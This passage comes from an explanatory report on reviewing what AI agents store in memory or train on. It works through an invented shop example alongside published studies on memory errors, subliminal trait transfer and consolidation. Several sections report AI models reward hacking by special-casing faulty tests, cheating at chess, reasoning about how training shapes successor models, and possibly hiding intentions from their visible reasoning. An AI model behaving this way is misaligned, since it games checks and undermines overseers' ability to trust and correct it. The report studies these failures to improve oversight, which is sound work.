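| GPT-5 mini judges each fact | 18.6 | 45.6 | 62.9 |
| Learned from this user only | 20.8 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Learned from other users only | 24.7 | 55.2 | 75.0 |
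| Warm-Start UCB | 25.2 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Perfect knowledge of later use | 54.3 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

The improvement over keeping everything is small, and all the gates are far from perfect. GPT-5 mini did worse than having no gate, even though its instructions took the free space into account. It fell further behind with larger stores because it kept rejecting facts that would have fitted. If Ji and colleagues had counted only useless entries, they might have mistaken this strictness for good judgement.

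### What reviewers don't find out

Some mistakes at every human gate in this report stay hidden in this way. When the manager discards a draft, or a rule blocks it, nobody sees the later conversation in which it would have helped. If the shop trains only on highly rated conversations, it doesn't find out what the model could have learned from the others. An operator who takes over from a robot doesn't learn whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

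An experiment on trust suggests how this affects people's judgement. In Psychological Science, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning reported that people who watched short videos of strangers underestimated how many would honour their trust in an economic game. Some participants learned the outcome only when they chose to trust the stranger, so they never found out when they had wrongly distrusted someone. They remained more cynical than participants who learned the outcome every time.

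Reviewers of memories may not become too strict in the same way, because tired reviewers tend to approve too much and a wrong memory can go unnoticed for months. But if reviewers do become too strict, their own results are unlikely to correct them.

The standard remedy is to accept a random sample of the items the gate would have rejected. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this with one of Helmbold and colleagues' apple-tasting algorithms. It also keeps a separate error count for each type of decision, since some types are much more common than others. The shop could likewise sample rejected notes about deliveries separately from rejected notes about refunds.

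The payment company Stripe did this with suspected card fraud. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a fraud model that seemed to get much worse when Stripe retrained it a year later on the same amount of data. The earlier model had been blocking payments, so Stripe no longer saw how those payments would have turned out. Stripe first addressed this by letting through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked.

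Manapat explains the calculation with invented figures. Of a million payments, the model marks 100,000 for blocking, and Stripe lets a sample of 5,000 through. Each sampled payment represents 20 marked ones, so if 4,000 prove fraudulent, the model marked about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments the model accepted, for a total of about 90,000, so the model marked about 89% of all frauds. The other 1,000 sampled payments are legitimate, so blocking every marked payment would stop about 20,000 legitimate ones.

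Letting payments through at a fixed 5% rate wastes money on obvious fraud. Stripe's better version lets through more payments near the threshold and very few with extreme scores. Each payment let through is then weighted by one divided by its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 20% chance counts five times.

Rejected memories are easier to sample than rejected payments because the shop can study them without letting them influence the agent. The shop could put a random tenth of its rejected drafts in a separate file that the agent can't read, and run the agent's later searches on that file as well. If a search finds a rejected note about checking signatures, the manager can judge whether it would have helped. The sample shouldn't include anything that a customer asked the shop not to keep, since storing it would be harmful even if the agent never read it.

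### Four outcomes for a thousand memories

A comparison of gates has to include both the wrong memories each gate keeps and the good ones it drops. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 memories, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and drops 5% of the good ones. A tired reviewer catches 30% and drops 2%. An automatic gate catches 70% and drops 15%.

| Gate | Wrong ones kept | Good ones dropped | Total kept | Share wrong |
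|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Careful reviewer | 20 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Tired reviewer | 70 | 18 | 952 | 7.4% |
| Automatic gate | 30 | 135 | 795 | 3.8% |

At 20 seconds each, a person needs about five and a half hours to review them all.

The automatic gate has a much lower share of wrong memories than the tired reviewer. It keeps 40 fewer wrong memories but drops 117 more good ones, so it is the better choice only if keeping a wrong memory does at least 2.9 times as much harm as losing a good one. The tired reviewer may do less damage when the memories are about a customer's favourite colour, but the automatic gate probably does less when they are lessons about refunds.

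The careful reviewer makes fewer of both errors than the automatic gate, but takes time. Suppose an hour of review costs €25 and losing a good memory costs €1. Full review then costs about €139. Compared with the automatic gate, it keeps 90 more good memories and 10 fewer wrong ones, so it is worth the money if a wrong memory costs at least about €5, which is less than one improper refund for a lamp would cost.

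The result also depends on how common wrong memories are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same careful reviewer would catch 8 of them and drop about 50 good ones. A gate that works well for an agent that makes many mistakes can therefore do more harm than good after the agent improves.

A sample of rejected memories would clearly show the automatic gate's main weakness, which is that it is too strict. The gate rejects 205 memories, and 135 of them are good. If the manager checks a random 41 of the rejected memories, about 27 should turn out to be good. The manager also has to sample the accepted memories to find the wrong ones that got through.

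### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A person who reviews every memory spends most of that time on memories that are easy to judge. In a mixed design, the automatic gate decides the clear cases and the person reviews the rest.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the gate marks 200 of the 1,000 memories as uncertain. These include 20 of the 30 wrong memories it would have kept and 100 of the 135 good ones it would have dropped. It would have judged the other 80 correctly, of which 20 are wrong and 60 are good. The careful reviewer checks all 200 with the same accuracy as before. This takes 67 minutes, a fifth of the time needed for full review, and leaves 18 wrong memories among 875, or 2.1%, which is slightly better than full review achieves.

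This works only if the gate's confidence is low for the memories it gets wrong. If the 200 were no different from the others, the store would have 28 wrong memories among 811, or 3.5%, which is hardly better than the automatic gate alone. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones.

When automatic judges are wrong, they are often highly confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined judges that choose the better of two answers. Of GPT-6's wrong choices, 25–41% had a confidence of at least 0.9. For JEV, a cheaper judge, the share was 12–21%. If a shop sent people only the choices with confidence below 0.9, the reviewers would see none of these errors. A proposed memory usually has no reference answer, and on prose without one, all the judges tested were close to chance and still confident.

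The mixed design is largely untested for agent memory. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds few methods that use uncertainty to decide when to store or remove an entry. The best measurements come from other kinds of selection.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested the design on content moderation, where a language model decides whether posts break rules about subjects such as hate and violence. A second, simpler model estimates the chance that each decision is right, using the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear rule. Decisions with a low estimate go to a person. The response depends on the reason for the uncertainty, because a person can look up missing evidence, but an unclear rule needs rewriting. In the shop, the missing evidence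 might be a courier's record, and the unclear rule might be a refund policy that doesn't mention neighbours who sign for parcels.

One test covered about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. The method sent 148 of the decisions (16%) to people. The published accuracy scores imply that these included about 105 of the errors. A simpler rule, based on the gap between the model's two most probable answers, sent 331 decisions to people and caught only about 12 more errors.

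The study reports that the new method cut costs by 71% compared with the simpler rule, from $132 to $38. But its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the losses and then also subtracts the error's cost. In the experiment, one review cost about 0.64 times as much as one missed error. If each caught error is counted once and a missed error costs one unit, the new method costs about 140 units, much less than the simpler rule (about 245) but only slightly less than no review (150). If a review cost a tenth as much as a missed error, the new method would cost about 60 units and the simpler rule about 66, both far less than no review. All these figures assume that people recognise every error they review.

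The second model helped less with short videos in 12 languages. For three of the nine language models tested, it was no cheaper than a simple measure of confidence.

Developers can also use the mixed design to prepare training data. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each of many pairs and trained a reward model on its choices. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's mistakes tended to be in pairs where agreement was weak or absent. They automatically reversed the choices with the strongest disagreement and sent the next ones to people. They then trained a new reward model on the human choices, each counted several times, and on the choices that seemed most reliable, and repeated the process.

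On a collection of chats, this raised agreement with people's choices on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the data. On summaries of forum posts, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7%. Each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for the chats, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries. Without any human labels, repeating the process brought almost no improvement.

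Xu and colleagues also trained chat models on the resulting data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with those of a common starting model. The model trained with targeted labels won 58.1% of its comparisons, and the one trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%. They think their selection removed some of the noise in the human labels. But a language model judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer the answers of the model trained with targeted labels.

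This method could miss a consistent mistake. If GPT-4o always preferred generous refunds, the reward model would learn the same preference and agree strongly with the wrong choices, so those choices would look safe. Xu and colleagues therefore ask people to check a sample of the choices that look safest, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. They found no serious disagreement in their experiments.

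*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) combined the two kinds of check on data from clinical-trial documents. People reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with the language model on 35. They also reviewed 24 random items from the rest and agreed with it on all 24. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 10% of the remaining items were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

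## When every item passes and the result is still wrong

A random sample can reveal wrong items that a gate let through, but some failures can happen when no item is wrong. An agent can combine true facts into a memory that its records don't support. A model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait, or learn a bad habit from examples that all have the right answer. A reviewer who checks each piece correctly can still miss these failures, unlike the errors in the driving agent, which spread from stored runs that were plainly wrong.

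### True facts joined into an unsupported memory

Suppose a customer of the shop complains about a slow delivery and, in the same week, returns a cracked vase for a refund. The agent writes the memory "Customer received a refund because of a slow delivery". A reviewer who checks the delivery and the refund finds both in the log. Nothing in the log supports the "because", but the memory gives the agent a precedent for refunding slow deliveries.

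Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, looked for such errors in 400 readable memories that language models had written from two public collections of long conversations. According to one memory, Sharon Brown was actively building a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the conversations, she only hoped to found an academy, and the support of the people around her came up separately.

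Liu and Zhao break a memory *m* into "obligations", the claims and relations that must all hold for the memory to be true. If *O(m)* is the set of obligations and *E* the available evidence, the verdict is

$$Y(m,E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E \text{ supports every } o \in O(m) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for three claims: the user moved to Boston, the user had a new job, and the job was the reason for the move. A reviewer who checks only the first two can approve the memory even if nothing supports the third. In a controlled test, language models that checked memories fact by fact missed most of the unsupported relations between facts. Qwen3-30B found 16.5% of them, and Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B found none. When the same models judged each memory as a whole, Qwen found 60.8%, Gemma 93.7% and Llama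 59.5%.

The evidence for a memory can also lie outside the sources attached to it. The programs that wrote the 400 memories cited passages for each one, but those passages weren't enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Liu and Zhao then searched the earlier conversation and added up to 12 passages, which gave about 60% of the doubtful memories enough support. A reviewer who saw only the original citations might therefore have rejected many true memories. Roughly a fifth of all the memories still lacked support.

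They tested three versions of an automatic gate on the 391 memories with a clear verdict. Of these, 313 had support and 78 didn't. The table gives the error counts implied by the published rates.

| Model and what it checked | Unsupported memories kept (of 78) | Supported memories dropped (of 313) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, cited passages | 66 | 30 |
| Qwen, wider history | 63 | 31 |
| Qwen, wider history and obligations | 60 | 29 |
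| Gemma, cited passages | 52 | 51 |
| Gemma, wider history | 60 | 9 |
| Gemma, wider history and obligations | 46 | 19 |
| Llama, cited passages | 65 | 17 |
| Llama, wider history | 70 | 8 |
| Llama, wider history and obligations | 69 | 8 |

Every version kept more than half of the unsupported memories. With no gate, 20% of the stored memories would have been unsupported. The strictest version, Gemma with the obligations, would have reduced this to 13.5%. The wider history helped Gemma and Llama recognise true memories, but it also led them to accept more unsupported ones.

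Another experiment suggests why. Liu and Zhao gave Qwen false memories together with passages containing the true facts behind them. Qwen accepted 65–88% of the memories, depending on the type of check, but at most about 10% when the passages were replaced with irrelevant ones of the same length. Seeing the true facts apparently made Qwen more likely to accept the false connection between them. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox, because many valid memories also depend on facts from several places. People might make the same mistake when they see the slow delivery and the refund side by side, but the study tested only models.

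A longer checklist isn't a reliable fix. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and asked the models to confirm four additional statements, all true. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

A memory can also lose its support after someone approves it. When models repeatedly rewrote their memories, they often restated plans or possibilities as facts. For Qwen, the share of memories with such a change rose from 12.0% when it first wrote them to 92.6% in the fourth round. The set of memories and the number of citations also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

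Both kinds of gate error affected later answers. Liu and Zhao asked models questions whose answers each depended on one particular memory. Replacing the correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing a needed memory raised it by 93 to more than 99 points. These results apply to questions that depend on a particular memory, and most questions in ordinary use may not depend on one.

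Language models gave most of the verdicts in this study, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. A careful person with the whole history could still catch the error about Sharon Brown by reading the memory as one statement. An error would be harder to catch if an agent retrieved two true memories and joined them only when answering a customer, because the false statement would not exist yet when the reviewer approved the memories.

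### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told one language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue number sequences. They then trained a second model, the student, on those sequences, and it also tended to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning. The student acquires the preference through changes to its weights and has no memory that a person could read.

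Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. In one version, they instructed the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, to love wolves. They then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers and filtered out every answer that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the wolf instruction. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

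Someone could have read all 10,000 training lists without finding any mention of wolves. Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training under the best settings, with Qwen's standard opening instruction, it mentioned them in 50.4%.

Some of the signal may be spread across the whole collection of lists rather than contained in any single one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw at those frequencies. In three small Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. Because each number was drawn independently, its position and neighbours carried no information about the animal, so the preference must have come from how often numbers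 appeared across the collection.

This doesn't hold for every model. In four models from another family, OLMo, the random lists kept only 5–36% of the effect. Earlier experiments with larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers can matter too.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found transfer when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explained this with a mathematical argument about shared starting weights, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights.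 If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta$$

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on numbers tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if the trait has nothing to do with numbers. If the student starts with different weights, the same change Δ may have a different effect on it, and the argument no longer applies. Even if both start with the same weights, the argument doesn't guarantee that the trait will become visible. It also covers only teachers whose weights changed, and in many of the experiments the teacher got its trait from an instruction instead.

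Tang and colleagues tested how much the student's origin matters by comparing models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows their results for Pythia models trained on numbers. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal over a matching control.

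| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point isn't necessary, but without it the effect was usually tiny. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability.

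The difference mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train a smaller model from a larger one. The students wrote the training texts themselves, and a filter removed references to the animal. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Tang and colleagues point out that filtering the text leaves those probabilities available to the student. When they also removed animal names from the probabilities in a related test, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear between copies of the same model.

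### How far the effect reaches

A preference for wolves is harmless, and an instruction can produce it as easily as training can. So in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex behaviour can pass through unrelated data. The group includes three of the researchers who first described subliminal learning.

Researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 everyday requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Another student, trained on answers from the original model before its counting training, scored 26.6%. A different model, Nemotron, gained nothing from a counting teacher's answers, although it could learn the task from direct examples.

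In another experiment, the researchers altered a teacher model so that it cheated in a chess game it couldn't win honestly. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each number as well as the numbers themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about training on ordinary text.

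Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training. Some of their strongest results depended on unusual settings. Nief and colleagues describe subliminal learning as a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins never transferred. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary, but that model was very small.

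Transfer is more likely when the teacher and student are the same model, a condition that a shop easily meets by retraining its agent on the agent's own best conversations. Suppose an agent that has become too generous with refunds also answers questions about sizes and colours. The manager might discard every conversation about money and train the next version on the rest. No experiment has tested this case, but a clean set of answers about sizes wouldn't rule out the next version being too generous as well.

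### Right answers that teach a bad habit

A model can also learn something from examples that their final answers don't show. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model only on acceptable solutions to programming problems, and it became more likely to cheat. This result, too, is about changes to a model's weights.

Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. To pass them all, the model had to write an exception for the wrong test. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without properly doing the task behind it.

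They first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions, and it produced hacks 28% of the time. They then selected solutions without hacks from ten attempts at each problem. A language model checked the selection, and Azarbal inspected many of the answers by hand and found two or three hacks that the model had missed, which were removed. The final set had 146 examples.

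The researchers removed the instruction that encouraged hacking from the training examples. After training, they tested the model on new problems of the same kind. It hacked significantly more often than before training, even though every example had an honest answer. When they left the instruction in, hacking decreased.

They attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning before the answers. In one example, the model's program had to return the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, but a test expected 20. The model noticed the error and considered an exception to get around it, but then wrote the program correctly. Of the reasoning texts, 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% recognised that a test was wrong. Training made such reasoning more likely even when the instruction that had prompted it was absent, and the model may then have acted on it more often.

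In the shop, this could happen if a manager told the agent to keep ratings high, even by bending the refund policy, and then trained it only on conversations where it followed the policy. The agent might still reason about how to please customers at the shop's expense.

Subliminal learning could explain part of the increase, since GPT-4o-mini had written its own training examples. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o then hacked more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked frequently, hacked less often. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the original instruction left in. Subliminal learning is usually weak between different models, so the visible reasoning probably contributed.

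Readers raised several objections on the forum where the post appeared. One suspected that the supposedly clean examples still contained hacks. Azarbal cited the manual inspection and an earlier version of the experiment that had produced the same effect. In that version, the model chose between two finished programs, so nobody needed to judge whether an answer was a hack.

Another reader thought the selection might favour hacking. If the problems that invite hacks drop out, the remaining examples may contain talk of hacking mainly because there was little opportunity to do it. Azarbal replied that ten attempts per problem often yielded an honest solution even when hacks were common. This reduces the concern but may not remove it, because a problem would still drop out if all ten attempts were hacks.

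The most useful suggestion was to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the whole cause. Azarbal agreed this would be valuable, but the published experiment doesn't include it. The experiment also doesn't show whether longer training would eventually reduce hacking, as one reader expected.

Azarbal and colleagues say their method is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Few developers would ask for bad behaviour, keep the good answers and then delete the request. The finding still weakens the assumption that a model learns only good behaviour if every rewarded outcome is good. The method can also work in the opposite direction. In later work, Azarbal and other researchers generated answers with instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them with more tolerant instructions.

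A stricter reviewer could reject examples with suspicious reasoning, but would probably miss some of the problem. Azarbal considered only two of ten randomly sampled examples clearly suspicious and one borderline. Rewarding a model for clean reasoning is also risky, because the model may learn to leave its intentions out of the text while still acting on them.

### Testing the changed system

A reviewer can't read every combination of memories. Even 1,000 memories form 499,500 pairs, and at 20 seconds a pair, one person would need almost 2,800 hours to read them. It is more practical to test the agent with all its memories. The shop could give it a set of invented refund requests, then repeat the test without the memories about deliveries. If the agent now refunds fewer customers who aren't entitled to a refund, some of those memories are contributing to the wrong refunds, even if each is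 true.

Developers need to test a model after changing its weights and before releasing it, and a comparison model can help them find what caused a change in its behavior. In the letter-counting experiment, the second student was trained on the same requests as the first, but with answers from an unaltered model. It didn't improve, so the researchers could rule out the extra training alone as the explanation for the first student's improvement. A shop that suspected its old agent had passed on its generosity to the new one could train a similar comparison model and test it and the new agent on the same refund cases.

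The test conditions also affect the result. When Nief and colleagues removed Qwen's standard opening instruction, the student that had mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers mentioned them in only 12.9%. A company could miss such a change if it tests its agent with different instructions from those it uses with customers.

Direct questions can also miss a change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers shifted how they represented images internally, towards the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the thing in question. Students of teachers that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite animal, so that question alone would not have revealed the shift. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a shop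 worried about generous refunds should also test for generous discounts and free replacements.

Outsiders can plant misleading content in what an agent stores or a developer trains on, which is another reason not to rely on each item looking harmless. A model can also have more than one motive for behaving well during training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), published in October by the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape later models.

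## Correcting memories and approving updates afterwards

A memory can become wrong after someone has approved it. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an agent that reported a vendor approval as still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier. A reviewer couldn't have caught this when the agent stored the memory, because it was true then. Other errors get past the reviewer and show up only in their effects. Suppose the shop's manager notices in June that refunds have doubled since March. Someone then has to find the lesson that caused the increase, undo it and work out what else it has already caused.

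### Tracing and undoing a memory

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agents, the manager can search the memory store for "refund" and find the entry "Quick refunds lead to top ratings". The log described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* shows which session wrote the entry, so the manager can open that session's transcript and see that the courier had recorded a signature.

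The log also helps developers find the damage. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software records when an agent reads a memory file as well as when it writes one. A developer can list the later sessions that opened the file and check the refunds in them. Opening the file doesn't prove that the lesson changed the agent's reply, but the list is much shorter than a list of all refunds since March.

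Copying a memory's earlier text back adds a new version and leaves the mistake in the history. This works even after someone has deleted the memory, because its versions remain. It wouldn't help much in the lamp case, since the first version was already wrong and the manager has to write a better sentence. Another agent may be changing the same file, so the developer can have the edit go through only if the text hasn't changed since they read it.

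The history may not reach back far enough because of the 30-day limit on old versions. The service always keeps the most recent versions, so a file that changes rarely may have a longer history, but one that agents update daily could have lost its March versions by June.

Removing personal data takes another step, called redaction. If the agent has stored a customer's diagnosis, deleting it from the current file leaves it in the older versions. Redaction erases the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed the file and when. It doesn't work on the current version, so the developer must replace or delete that version first. The diagnosis may also be in the session transcript, which the service keeps until the developer deletes it. Until then, a review of past sessions could write the diagnosis into memory again.

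### Rewriting the store between sessions

Such reviews are the purpose of consolidation, which Anthropic calls dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the procedure for its hosted agents, still a research preview:

1. The developer selects a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, and can add general instructions, such as to concentrate on delivery problems.
2. The software makes a copy of the store.
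3. A Claude model compares the copy with the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
4. A person can read the new store and edit it.
5. The developer connects future sessions to the new store or discards it. The original store doesn't change at any point.

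The fourth step is optional. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes how developers can let updates happen automatically or review changes before they take effect.

A person who reviews the new store can see related memories side by side, which they can't do when drafts arrive one at a time. But merging moves text between files, so a comparison of old and new versions may show hundreds of unimportant changes. The reviewer also has to check the merged sentences against their sources, because models that rewrote their memories in Liu and Zhao's tests often restated plans as facts.

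Preferring the latest value can also cause mistakes. If the shop makes one exception to its return period at Christmas, the newest entry on returns describes the exception, although the older one is still the rule. The manager can't prevent this by telling the model to keep one sentence verbatim and change another, because the instructions work best as general guidance. Anthropic advises developers to make such edits directly in the new store. A slow review may also leave the new store out of date, because it starts as a copy and presumably lacks anything that agents add to the original during the review.

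Anthropic reports that Harvey, a legal AI company, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or the comparison, or mention whether anyone reviewed the changes, so it is weak evidence that dreaming helps and no evidence that human review does.

### A wrong note in *Pokémon Red*

The clearest published example of a correction is Anthropic's *Pokémon* case, in which a wrong note about a building kept Claude from reaching the next city. As 机器之心 describes it, Claude had to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a ledge that players can't climb, and dropping down it puts them back on the road they came from.

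Claude used the Pokémon Center as its landmark. The building is on the west side of Mount Moon, but Claude noted that it was on the east side. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mount Moon as finished. A few steps later it dropped down the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west and kept the wrong note.

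Anthropic then ran a dream on the memory folder. The model compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, Claude walked back to Mount Moon, crossed it and reached Cerulean City. In the run with the original notes, Claude dropped down the ledge a third time and then wrote that it should stop going in circles. It received an automatic reply to continue, and it retreated to an earlier town to heal.

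This single case doesn't show how often dreaming finds wrong notes or damages correct ones. No person took part in the correction, although someone with the transcripts could have made it.

The case was also favourable because the transcripts contained the answer. In the shop, the transcripts would show that the customer received a quick refund and left five stars. They also contain the courier's signature, but a model that compares notes with transcripts would detect a problem only if it had the refund policy. The manager could put the policy in a read-only store for the agent or in the instructions for the dream.

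### Deleting memories by their record of use

A program can check whether a memory has helped, rather than checking whether it agrees with past events, as dreaming does. Xiong and colleagues tested this on the health-records, driving and network-intrusion agents from their comparison of storage policies.

Their first method deletes examples that the agent has seldom retrieved during a certain period. The second looks at what happened after the agent used an example. If the agent has retrieved example *i* a total of *f* times, and Φ is the evaluator's score for each task in which it did so, the program deletes the example when

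$$f_i > n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi_m \leq \beta$$

An example must be used at least *n* times before it can be deleted, so that one unlucky task doesn't remove it, and β is the lowest acceptable average. Xiong and colleagues also combined the two methods. The same evaluator decided what to store and scored the later tasks. It was either the language-model judge, called "coarse" in the table, or the strict evaluator, which had the correct answers.

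The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Evaluator and deletion method | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Coarse, seldom used | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Coarse, poor results | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
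| Coarse, both | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict, seldom used | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict, poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Strict, both | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Deleting memories judged to have led to poor results raised the network agent's score from 63.33% to 67.67% with the strict evaluator, or 52 more correct answers out of 1,200. With the coarse evaluator, it lowered the score from 60.67% to 53.08%, or 91 fewer correct answers. Xiong and colleagues explain that a language model with little knowledge of the task sometimes misjudges the results and removes good examples.

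The coarse evaluator approved more of the agent's work with deletion than without it, even though the agent got more of it wrong, so its approvals gave no sign of the problem. Without deletion, the evaluator had accepted 983 new examples. With deletion, it must have accepted at least 1,015, because the store grew from 100 to 1,115 entries despite the deletions. If the shop judged its memories by the star ratings that followed, "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" would probably be among the last it deleted.

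Deleting seldom-used examples makes human review easier. With the strict evaluator, it shrank the health-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering the score. At a minute per entry, a full reading would take five hours instead of seventeen. The method worked in these tests because the agents had many similar examples. A shop's only note about a customer's allergy may go unused for a year and still be the most important one, so the manager might exempt such notes from automatic deletion.

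### When the facts change

An agent can also keep relying on an outdated memory because it worked in the past. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each kind of task. The right choice later changed without notice. An agent that kept all its memories active then succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. An agent that withdrew contradicted memories succeeded in 95.0%.

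A simple program made the choices, with no language model involved, so the percentages don't predict how much a real agent would suffer. The experiment does show how memory can become worse than none. Zhou and colleagues express the condition as

$$\xi\eta > b$$

where ξ is the chance that a search returns the outdated memory, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* is the benefit from the memories that are still correct. If the outdated memory comes up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, it spoils 30% of them. The other memories would have to improve success by at least 30 percentage points to make up for this.

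Another policy replaced each old entry with the newest successful experience. It did no better, at 21.0%. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it never had a success to replace the entry with. A shop that saves only successful conversations to memory could have the same problem, since it would leave out the failures that would reveal an outdated lesson.

The mechanism that worked counts how often recent evidence supports or contradicts each memory. With *s* supporting and *f* contradicting results, it estimates the chance that the memory is still valid as

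$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and withdraws the memory when *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This alone would be slow. A memory that has been right 20 times would have to fail 49 times before *q* dropped far enough. A second rule therefore looks only at recent results and withdraws the memory when fewer than 34% of them were successful. The agent can no longer retrieve a withdrawn memory, but it stays in an archive, where a person can inspect it and the system can bring it back if the facts change again.

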